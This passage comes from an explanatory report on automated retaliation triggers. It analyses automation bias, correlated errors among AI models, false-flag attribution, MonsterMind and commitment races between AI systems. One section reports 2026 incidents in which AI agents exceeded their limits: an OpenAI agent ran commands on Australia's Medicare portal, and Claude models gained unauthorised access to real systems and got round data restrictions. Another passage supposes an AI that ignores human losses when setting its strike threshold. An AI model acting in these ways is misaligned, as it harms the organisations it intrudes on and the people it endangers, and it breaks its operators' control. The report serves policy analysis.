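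### People who go along with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and let it replace one's own judgement. Depp and Scharre doubt that someone can watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly recognise a rare failure and take over.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), another post on Podvig's blog, reconstructs the night of 3 June minute by minute. At 2.28 NORAD reported that all was clear, but the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference at 2.39. A minute later NORAD judged the information false. The officer still raised the conference to the more serious level at 2.49, which led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The alert ended at 2.58, 33 minutes after it began.

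On 6 June the error returned while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, although it knew the system had been producing false warnings. The post argues that operators gave too much weight to a display of random numbers when the sensors showed no attack. Their checklists had no option for distrusting the equipment, and the operators did not improvise one.

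Automation bias explains only part of this incident. Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were false, and they say the officer called the more serious conference to end the incident and inform everyone. Podvig calls this explanation "way too generous". Even if it is right, the procedure kept leading to new actions after people had stopped believing the warning.

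The wording on a screen can also influence the person reading it. Depp and Scharre give the example of an AI that detects a missile being fueled. If the display shows "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that the evidence may not support.

AI could reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to help the United States Space Force reject false missile tracks. AI might also detect a faulty sensor, or compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones. Agahi warns that such systems may still lack the political and military context needed to recognise a real threat. If every operator and every trigger relied on the same filter, they would also share its mistakes.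 A person adds an independent check only if some of their evidence has not passed through that filter.

### Letting several sensors vote

A designer can reduce *F* by requiring several sensors or AI models to agree. In Aambø's model, each of *n* members votes for retaliation with probability *p* after a real attack and *q* when there has been none. If retaliation needs at least τ votes and the members make their mistakes independently, then

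*R* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = τ to *n*.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from *n*. The formula for *F* is the same with *q* in place of *p*. Here are the results for four members with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05:

| Votes needed | *R*, retaliation after an attack | *F*, retaliation without one |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | 0.9999 | 0.19 |
| Two of four | 0.996 | 0.014 |
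| Three of four | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Four of four | 0.66 | 0.000006 |

Requiring three votes instead of two reduces *R* by about 5 percentage points and makes false retaliation about 29 times less likely. *R* is still far above the 5 per cent that deters the attacker in the strike-and-answer game, even under the unanimous rule.

Aambø nevertheless finds that requiring two votes out of four usually works best. Averaged over 13 sets of assumed probabilities, this rule gives an *R* of about 0.92 and an *F* of about 0.12. Aambø ranks the rules by *R* minus *F*, which counts a percentage point of false retaliation the same as one of missed retaliation. That is a poor measure for a weapon that might start a war, especially if a much lower *R* would still deter. Aambø presents the results as illustrations and does not recommend a policy.

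A small *F* can also add up over many votes. If each of the 147 possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's report had led to a separate vote under the three-of-four rule, the chance of at least one false retaliation in those 18 months would have been about 7 per cent. The real chance could be higher, since each voter might be more likely to make a mistake in ambiguous cases like these.

### Why copies of one model are not independent

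Aambø calls the assumption of independence "highly unlikely" to hold in a real coalition, whose members share intelligence and influence one another. The assumption would be even less realistic for four copies of one AI model reading the same data. If the copies always vote alike, every voting rule gives an *R* of 0.9 and an *F* of 0.05. Under a rule requiring three votes out of four, false retaliation is then about a hundred times more likely than the table shows. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that combining perfectly correlated models brings no gain. Copies that read separate sensors would do somewhat better.

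Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* at 9 and φ at 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. Four models with the same correlation would be worth about 1.8. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, although independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

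Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two models. If they wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both do so is

*q*₁*q*₂ + ρ√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂)).

If both probabilities are 0.05, independent models would both be wrong 0.25 per cent of the time. Gorbett and colleagues measured one kind of error correlation, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and found 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. With those figures, the formula gives joint error rates of about 2 per cent and 1.5 per cent. Both are far above 0.25 per cent, so choosing models from different companies removes only a small part of the problem.

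How well voting among more than two models works depends on how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that estimates based on pairs of models understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on some kinds of problem, including open-ended mathematics and code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more similar.

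*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports the closest test to a military trigger. The researchers repeated a 1986 experiment in which people independently wrote programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time AI agents wrote 48 acceptable versions, and the researchers ran each on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

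Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for single versions to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. About two thirds of the possible groups had no failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that deliberately varied groups of models gave fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks than other groups of similar ability. The varied groups also left more questions unanswered on the hardest benchmark, which would be useful in a trigger that does not fire when its models cannot agree.

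These experiments used language tasks and short programs, so their numbers do not predict how well AI models would detect an attack. They suggest that a designer should measure how often all the voters fail together, rather than multiply their separate error rates. Ron and colleagues' result also means that different models can share a mistake because their instructions are unclear. If the rule doesn't define an attack precisely, adding more models may not prevent these shared mistakes.

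### When firing is worth the risk

The right trigger threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *P* be the probability, given all the evidence, that an attack has happened. L_wrong is the loss from retaliating without an attack, and L_miss is the loss from failing to retaliate after a real one. The expected loss from firing is (1 − *P*) × L_wrong, and the expected loss from holding fire is *P* × L_miss. Firing is therefore better only if

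*P* > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss).

If retaliating by mistake is 19 times as bad as failing to retaliate, the threshold is 95 per cent. In the earlier example, two independent sensors that agree would meet it, but one sensor, or two with the shared fault, would not. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) describes a similar balance for intelligence analysts, who must weigh false warnings against missed ones and leave enough time to respond.

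It is hard to say how large L_miss should be. In the strike-and-answer game, the victim can only lose by retaliating, so failing to retaliate is not a loss. The owner has to count other losses, such as further attacks that retaliation would have prevented or reduced credibility with other rivals. A designer who sets the threshold in advance can also count the attacks that the threat deters. But to deter them, *R* only has to meet the deterrence condition with a reasonable margin, so the designer can choose the strictest threshold that does so.

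An AI system might also leave out losses that matter to people. Clifton points out that a conflict may be harmful to humans without being harmful by the AI systems' own standards. Suppose the AI system would lose 40 and people would lose 900 from a mistaken strike, while the AI system would lose 60 from failing to answer a real attack. If the AI counts only its own losses, it sets its threshold at 40/(40 + 60), or 40 per cent. If it counted the human losses too, the threshold would be 940/(940 + 60), or 94 per cent. With two sensors that share a fault and a 49 per cent chance that the attack is real, the AI would fire under the first threshold but not the second.

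People might also suffer losses if the AI failed to retaliate, for example because the rival attacked again. If those losses came to 100, the correct threshold would fall from 94 to about 85 per cent. Ignoring human losses makes the threshold too low if the harm from a mistaken strike, relative to the harm from a missed one, is greater for people than for the AI. That seems likely when retaliation would hit power grids or cities. Spite could lower the threshold further, because an AI that values harm to its rival would count some of the damage from a mistaken strike as a gain.

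### Two triggers facing each other

If two rivals both install automatic retaliation, a mistake by either mechanism can start the exchange. Suppose each has a 0.1 per cent chance of firing by mistake in a year, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one misfires is almost 0.2 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over 50 years. With only one mechanism, the 50-year chance would be about 4.9 per cent.

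If one side's mechanism fires on a false alarm, the other side's mechanism might work as intended, detecting a real strike and retaliating against a rival that never meant to attack. L_wrong, the loss from retaliating wrongly, therefore has to include the damage from the rival's response. This raises how certain each side's mechanism must be before it fires.

A false alarm could also spread before either side fires. After the American alerts of 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the United States preparing its forces, raise their own alert, and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official could not promise that this would never happen, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. If one trigger treats the other side's precautions as evidence of an attack, the combined risk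 can exceed the sum of the separate risks.

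## Faked attacks and blame on the wrong party

A deceiver can choose when to fool a trigger and can corrupt several sensors at once, whereas accidental errors occur at random. A third party may fake an attack by one rival on another to make them fight. The perpetrator of a real attack may leave evidence that points to somebody else, or blind the trigger's sensors beforehand to prevent retaliation.

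### What each deceiver wants from the trigger

A provocateur may fake an attack to set off the trigger. Suppose it would gain 20 if two rivals fought and lose 4 by faking the attack. If the trigger responds to the fake evidence one time in ten, the provocateur gains 2 on average, less than the 4 it loses. If the trigger always responds, the provocateur comes out 16 ahead. The certainty that deters a rival therefore also makes the trigger more useful to an outsider. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), the economist Sandeep Baliga says, for example, that anyone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have every reason to make a hack look Chinese.

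An attacker may hide, or blind the trigger, to escape retaliation. In the strike-and-answer game, it attacks only if it puts its chance of escaping above 95 per cent. It cannot easily test the trick on the real trigger, so its uncertainty gives the victim some protection. An inspection that showed it the sensors would reduce that uncertainty.

A well-concealed attack can pass for an ordinary fault. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage from within. European security researchers eventually found the worm because it had spread to computers worldwide.

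Protecting a trigger against fake attacks can make it easier for a real attacker to disable. If retaliation requires votes from three of four sensors, a provocateur has to fake three readings, but an attacker can prevent retaliation by silencing two sensors. If one vote is enough, the attacker has to silence all four, but the provocateur needs to fake only one reading. Designers could count a silent sensor as a vote for retaliation, but then a power cut would count as evidence of an attack.

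### A model of uncertain blame

Baliga and colleagues model a defender who faces several potential attackers. At most one of them gets a chance to strike. The defender then receives a signal, such as which systems the intruder entered, where the servers were and how the intruder wrote the code, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The defender can err by responding to a false alarm, missing a real attack or misidentifying the attacker.

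In 1998, in a case known as Solar Sunrise, the American Department of Defense found intruders taking sensitive data from military networks while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The timing made Iraq look guilty, and investigators at first blamed it. The intrusions appeared to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel who were not working for Iraq.

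In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.

The model expresses each side's choice as a simple comparison. The defender gains *y* from punishing a guilty attacker, but ends up with *y* − 1 if the suspect is innocent. If β is the probability that the suspect is guilty, punishment is worthwhile on average only if

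β > 1 − *y*.

With *y* at one quarter, the defender has to be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It attacks if

*x* > (chance of retaliation if it attacks) − (chance of retaliation if it does not).

The subtraction matters because a rival that expects punishment anyway has less reason to behave.

Unlike the victim in the strike-and-answer game, this defender never loses by punishing an attacker it has correctly identified. Baliga and colleagues assume this to separate the problem of blame from the older problem of credibility, but an automated commitment would have to solve both.

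### How one aggressor shelters the others

Suppose A and B could both attack the same defender, and their attacks leave equally unclear evidence. If A attacks three times as often as B, the probability that an unclear attack came from B is 1/(3 + 1), or 25 per cent. If A then triples its rate of attack, the probability falls to 1/(9 + 1), or 10 per cent. B now looks less guilty, even though its behaviour has not changed. A defender that was only just willing to punish B before will now leave it alone, so B has more reason to attack.

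Baliga and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. If any attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before, and usually more often. Escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If A and B both doubled their attacks, B would still be responsible for the same share of them.

This result suggests that a defender should not watch only its most dangerous rival. If the defender assumed that A was behind every attack, B could attack without risk. Baliga and colleagues apply this to the American defence strategy of 2018, which concentrated on China and Russia. Ignoring smaller attackers encourages them, and their attacks make China and Russia look less suspicious.

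American officials say that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, launched a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency has also reported that Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Investigators identified the Russians in both cases, but an automated system might have retaliated against the wrong country before they had finished.

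In an extension of the model, the attacker chooses which rival to imitate. Other things being equal, it prefers a rival that attacks often and is easy to imitate. It also prefers one whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against that rival is more convincing and the defender is less likely to suspect anyone else. An AI system with a recognisable style of attack would therefore be a good one to impersonate.

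Knowing about this tactic can also make a defender reluctant to retaliate. In 2009 investigators traced GhostNet, which had infiltrated government and commercial computers around the world, to China. They thought the Chinese government might be responsible, but also that another state might be operating from inside China to mislead them. Baliga and colleagues write that the United States seems to have been very reluctant to retaliate. Such reluctance protects framed countries as well as guilty ones, and a machine that punished the apparent source would remove that protection.

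### When better evidence weakens deterrence

In the model, some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms does. Detecting more attacks also does if the defender always identifies the newly detected attackers correctly, or if better detection does not affect how well the defender can tell attackers apart.

A defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it without enough evidence to punish the culprit. After Solar Sunrise, the United States had reason to doubt that it could tell Iraqi hackers from independent ones. If that doubt stopped it from responding to real Iraqi attacks, it would have been better off not detecting the independent hackers. Those hackers would have behaved the same way, and an attack that looked Iraqi would have been more likely to be Iraqi.

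Other improvements can backfire. In a hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, and Iran has to be more than 75 per cent sure before it retaliates.

| | Before Iran's detection improves | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | One third | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | One third |
| Chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
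| Chance that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| How often Israel uses an opportunity to attack | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia uses an opportunity to attack | 50% | 100% |

Once some Israeli attacks look like Saudi ones, Iran can no longer be sure enough of who attacked to punish Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia starts to attack at every opportunity. Some of those extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran can't be sure enough to punish Israel either. As a result, Iran retaliates against no one, even though it now detects every Israeli attack.

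Stronger proof can lead to more attacks even with a single attacker. In another invented example, the United States retaliates two times in three when it sees what looks like an attack from North Korean servers. It then discovers code that only North Korea uses, though it finds this code in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. It now always retaliates when it finds the code, but only one time in three when it does not, because a false alarm then seems more likely than before. In response, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

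A defender bound to a fixed rule could avoid the North Korean problem by retaliating two times in three on either kind of evidence, as it did before the discovery. Such a rule would give an automated commitment an advantage over a defender that decides afresh each time. Iran could likewise keep both attackers at their old rates of attack by still punishing whichever country an attack seemed to come from. It would make more mistakes, however, because about 62 per cent of its strikes on Saudi Arabia would then follow Israeli attacks.

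These results depend on the assumption that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, because a secret improvement could only help the defender. The assumption is fairly realistic for an automated commitment, because the owner has to show a rival much of how the trigger works to make the threat credible.

### Committing to hold back after weak evidence

Baliga and colleagues prove that when a defender commits in advance to its best retaliation policy, no attacker attacks more often than it would without the commitment. They also prove that the defender retaliates at least as often after some kinds of evidence, though it may retaliate less after ambiguous evidence.

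Their example has one attacker, which gets a chance to attack half the time. The prize is worth either 1/4 or 1 to it, with equal probability. A strong warning follows half of all attacks, but also appears one sixth of the time when there has been no attack. An ambiguous warning appears one third of the time, whether or not there has been an attack.

| | Without commitment | With the best commitment |
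|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after a strong warning | 50% | 75% |
| Retaliation after an ambiguous warning | 50% | 0% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 50% | 25% |

With the commitment, attacking raises the attacker's chance of suffering retaliation by (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4, or one quarter. This added risk cancels out the smaller prize, so the attacker strikes only for the larger one. Retaliating after the ambiguous warning would not deter attacks any further, since the attacker is equally likely to set off that warning whether it attacks or not.

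Because the commitment makes attacks rarer, it also lowers the share of ambiguous warnings that accompany real attacks from half to a quarter. Retaliating after an ambiguous warning would then usually punish an innocent party. In this example, a machine that retaliated after every strong or ambiguous warning would prevent no more attacks than the restrained commitment does. The example is extreme because its ambiguous warning contains no information, but Baliga and colleagues show more generally that commitment favours retaliation after the more informative of two comparable signals.

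They use this result to criticise a proposal by the security writers Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and relying on it would increase the risk of punishing an innocent country. A defender's extra threats deter more when aimed at rivals whose attacks are easy to attribute, or whose decisions would change most in response to a slightly higher risk of punishment, than when aimed simply at its most aggressive rival.

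In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a weaker one can undermine it. A defender who is unsure of the culprit may choose the weaker weapon because a mistaken strike with it would hurt the defender less, and attackers know this. A defender could therefore gain by promising never to use the weaker weapon. This conclusion is less convincing for AI systems that could damage power grids or hospitals, because the model counts the harm a mistake does to the defender but not to bystanders.

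The model also has no provocateurs, meaning attackers who gain when the defender strikes somebody else. Each attacker cares only about its own prize and punishment. Adding a provocateur would strengthen the case for not retaliating when the evidence is easy to fake. It might also weaken the case for always retaliating when the evidence is strong, if the provocateur could fake that evidence too.

It is also unclear what would happen after a mistaken strike. Baliga and colleagues suggest that an innocent victim might retaliate and spread the conflict, but that it might do nothing if it could not tell who had struck it. Uncertainty about blame could then stop the conflict from spreading. An owner who has announced an automatic mechanism would probably lose that protection, since the victim would have an obvious suspect.

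### MonsterMind

In August 2014, *Wired* published James Bamford's profile of Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets. In it, Snowden described an NSA programme called MonsterMind. According to the description quoted in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), software would watch internet traffic for patterns that indicated a known or suspected attack, block the attack from entering the country, and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

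The public evidence for MonsterMind is thin. SecurityWeek reported that *Wired* had reviewed some of the leaked documents, but The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described *Wired*'s report as based on interviews with Snowden. Zetter (2014), also in *Wired*, wrote that details were scant and that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes, a weaker claim than Bamford's. Bamford called the programme "in the works", according to Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014). These accounts support the claim that the NSA planned automatic retaliation, but not that it ever put the plan into operation.

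Snowden objected that attackers often route their attacks through computers in innocent countries and can fake the source. Someone in China could have made an attack look Russian, and MonsterMind would have launched a U.S. counterattack on a target in Russia, whether the attacker wanted that or was only trying to hide.

His objection applies much more strongly to firing back than to blocking. A program can block harmful traffic without knowing who sent it, and a mistaken block may only interrupt a connection. To fire back, it has to identify the sender, and a mistake could start a war. Secrecy would also have kept MonsterMind from deterring anyone, as it did with Perimeter.

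### When an AI agent breaks in without orders

Evidence can identify the right party and still wrongly set off a trigger, because the intrusion may have happened without anyone there ordering it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, entered or misused other organisations' systems. None of these cases involved an automated retaliation mechanism, so applying them to triggers is an inference.

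The most prominent case involved Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which publishes data on the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Someone at OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models to research medical spending. The agent tried to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or deleted data.

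| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |

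OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that the Medicare portal was not the only government system involved.

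Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One intrusion happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only after finding a missed set of records in August, about seven months later.

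In October, Anthropic reported less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

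How often such incidents happen depends heavily on the task. After finding the January case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further incidents as serious as the original four, but many of those records came from tasks unrelated to hacking. The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

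A trigger that looked for the beginnings of an attack, as MonsterMind was supposed to, might have fired in response to the Medicare intrusion, though one that required serious damage would not have. An intruder that moves to a second target after failing at the first, runs commands on its server and looks through internal files could be preparing a much worse attack. A trigger that reacted within minutes might have fired weeks before OpenAI knew that its agent had done anything.

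If Australia had accused OpenAI during those weeks, the company could have denied the accusation in good faith. The denial would have been weak evidence, because a company that had ordered the intrusion would probably have denied it too. A rival deciding whether to retaliate would learn more from OpenAI's records of the agent's actions, but OpenAI would first have to find the right records, and the rival would have to trust them.

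Threats of retaliation are also badly suited to preventing these intrusions. A threat may persuade a developer to supervise its agents more closely, but the developer cannot call off an action it does not know about. The agent may not respond to the threat either, because if its instructions describe the target as part of a simulation, it has no reason to expect real retaliation.

Accidental intrusions could help deliberate attackers avoid blame, just as an aggressive rival does. If A's agents accidentally broke into a system nine times for every deliberate attack by B, and the evidence looked the same, B would be responsible for only 10 per cent of these intrusions and could attack with less risk of punishment. Even if investigators traced an attack to B, B could claim that one of its agents had acted without orders, an excuse made more believable by the disclosures of 2026.

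## Races to commit first

A careful owner would decide what counts as an attack, and how to identify the attacker, before locking in a retaliation mechanism. Rivalry may leave no time to do so. In the game of chicken, each driver wants to throw out the steering wheel before the other does, perhaps without thinking for long about whether that is wise. Researchers call this a commitment race. The argument that advanced AI systems might fall into one is theoretical, although experiments with people and with language models bear on parts of it.

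### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls agents that choose entirely by expected consequences both cowards and bullies. Such an agent ignores how its options came about. If giving in to a threat means losing 2 and defying it means losing 20, the agent gives in, even if the rival made the threat purely to exploit it. It also threatens others whenever it expects them to give in and not to retaliate.

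An agent of this kind does best if it has already committed when its rival decides what to do. It also has a reason not to look too closely at the rival first, because it might find that the rival has already committed and then adapt to that. The rival may also commit while the agent is still thinking. All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing early, before it has learned much.

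A system commits first in this sense only if its rival learns of the commitment before making its own. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, neither has influenced the other, and their commitments may conflict just as if they had been made at the same time.

Reputation normally keeps such behaviour in check. Even an agent that cares only about consequences won't give in to a threat if doing so would invite more threats. Kokotajlo thinks this restraint could fail when a single threat is devastating enough, or when an AGI does not expect to meet many other powerful agents later.

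One objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among AGIs too. Kokotajlo replies that people cannot bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas an AGI could alter its own code, and that some AGIs may be harder to punish than any person. People also do fight, especially where no authority governs them. For the argument about code to work, the AGI would also have to prove the change to its rival. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes high enough to justify much more work on them.

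### Dividing ten points

A game with made-up numbers illustrates the pressure to commit first. A and B have 10 points to divide, and each can commit to fighting unless it gets 7.

| | B does not commit | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not commit** | 5 each | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| **A commits** | A gets 7, B gets 3 | Both lose 20 |

If A commits and B finds out in time, B takes the 3, because it would lose 20 by fighting. The agent that commits first therefore gets 4 points more than the other. The game has two Nash equilibria of this type, one in which A gets more and one in which B does. (In a Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is the best answer to the other's actual plan.) Neither leads to a fight, but each agent prefers a different one.

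If neither can see what the other has done, there is also a symmetric equilibrium in which each commits with the same probability *p*. Committing then has to be worth exactly as much as not committing:

7(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5(1 − *p*) + 3*p*.

The solution is *p* = 2/25, or 8 per cent. Both agents commit, and so collide, with probability 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent. Each gets 4.84 on average, slightly less than the 5 it would get if neither could commit.

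If a collision costs each agent *D* instead of 20, the same calculation gives *p* = 2/(5 + *D*).

| Loss to each agent in a collision | Chance that each commits | Chance of a collision | Average result for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 4.60 |
| 20 | 8% | 0.64% | 4.84 |
| 95 | 2% | 0.04% | 4.96 |
| 995 | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 4.996 |

When a collision would be worse, both agents are so much more careful that they do better on average. This seems reassuring for AI systems that could cripple each other.

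The reassurance depends on each agent correctly guessing how likely the other is to commit, because a small difference in these guesses can determine whether they fight. When each agent loses 20 in a collision, A should commit if it thinks the chance that B will commit is below 8 per cent. If both agents put that chance at 5 per cent, both commit and collide, but if both put it at 10 per cent, neither commits and each gets 5.

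When the loss from a collision is 95, an agent commits only if it estimates the chance of a collision at below 2 per cent. But suppose each agent independently has a one in ten chance of being that confident. They then collide 1 per cent of the time, 25 times the equilibrium rate, and the loss from each collision is nearly five times as large as before.

### Bargaining before and after the programs are known

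DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) presents a more general model that does not assume equilibrium. Each agent bargains through a program that can respond to the other's program. For example, a program might demand everything from an opponent that it can prove will yield, and otherwise insist on at least half. The model divides the contest at time T, when both agents first know the single program that each has committed to.

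After T, each program specifies its demands and a fallback if bargaining fails, such as leaving the disputed resource alone or starting a fight. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource. If the programs commit to incompatible demands, each agent carries out its fallback.

The race happens before T. During this phase, an agent can think, develop better ways of committing, or commit itself gradually. A partial commitment rules out some later choices and leaves the rest open. For example, the agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor with a particular goal, or adopt a particular theory of how to decide. This lets it gain some of the advantage of moving early while putting off the details until it knows more.

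An agent can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Suppose A wants to use a subtle program but cannot yet prove that it is bound to it. B could use the delay to commit to a high demand, but this only helps B if A finds out and adapts. A can remove B's reason to try by closing the channel and showing B that it is closed. This is like putting on a blindfold in a game of chicken. DiGiovanni calls the tactic risky because B might do the same.

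Refusing to learn about a rival's commitments would be especially dangerous if those commitments were threats to retaliate, because a system may cross a red line it doesn't know about.

The model omits several things that matter for retaliation. It has only two agents, so reputation has no direct effect. Every commitment in it is fully credible, and it excludes the choices of the people who build the systems. DiGiovanni doubts that adding imperfect credibility would change which remedies look most promising. Imperfect credibility could still change how often fights occur, since a rival that doubts a red line may test it.

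### Why each side may stay in the dark

An agent could avoid a collision by reading its opponent's program before committing. DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), explains why an agent might refuse to. Suppose A has registered its program on a server that both sides trust. If B reads it before committing, B can choose a compatible demand. But A can foresee this and add a clause that demands more from any opponent that looked, since such an opponent is probably planning to adapt.

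In the splitting game, suppose A's clause commits it to demand 7 if B has looked and 5 if B has not. If B looks, it is guaranteed 3. If B commits blindly to an equal split, it gets 5, unless A demands 7 anyway, in which case both lose 20. B does better on average by staying blind if it thinks the chance of A demanding 7 anyway is below 8 per cent.

B could instead commit blindly but have its program lower its demand whenever the two programs clash. A can exploit this too, by demanding more from any program with such a clause. So B may leave the clause out and accept some risk of a fight.

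The agents might still coordinate if they reasoned so similarly that each could predict the other's choice from its own. DiGiovanni thinks sharing a theory of rational choice would not be enough. Two agents with the same theory can model the situation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts.

DiGiovanni does not assume a Nash equilibrium, because that would require the agents to have accurate beliefs about each other's programs. Each agent has a reason not to learn about the other's program before committing, since better information could leave it with a worse deal. DiGiovanni does not conclude that conflict is inevitable, or even that risking it must be rational.

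A defender of the equilibrium assumption could answer that advanced agents would learn to predict one another from past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that most of their earlier dealings would have had lower stakes or been protected by law, so it is unclear how to extrapolate from them.

The behaviour of existing language models gives some support to that reply. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at the lowest levels of escalation. In the middle range, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, so an opponent that relied on its early record would have badly misjudged its later actions.

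Predicting a model's behaviour from that of its predecessors can also fail. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations of Google's Flash models. In ten-round games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. None of these models could commit itself in advance, so the results don't show how committed agents would behave.

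### "If attacked" and "if you cross this line"

Commitments to strike back if attacked are much less likely to collide. If A and B both make one, each does best in the strike-and-answer game by holding back, and neither mechanism fires unless something goes wrong. B's commitment doesn't disadvantage A unless A was planning to attack.

An unprotected system may still hurry, because its rival could attack before the retaliation mechanism is ready. But once both systems have their mechanisms in place, it makes no difference which came first, whereas in the splitting game the order determines who gets 7 and who gets 3.

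The effect of a commitment to retaliate depends on where it draws the line. Suppose systems A and B share a supply of 100 megawatts, and each has bound itself to strike if it gets less than 60. No division can satisfy both. If each had set its threshold at 40 instead, they would have 20 megawatts left to bargain over.

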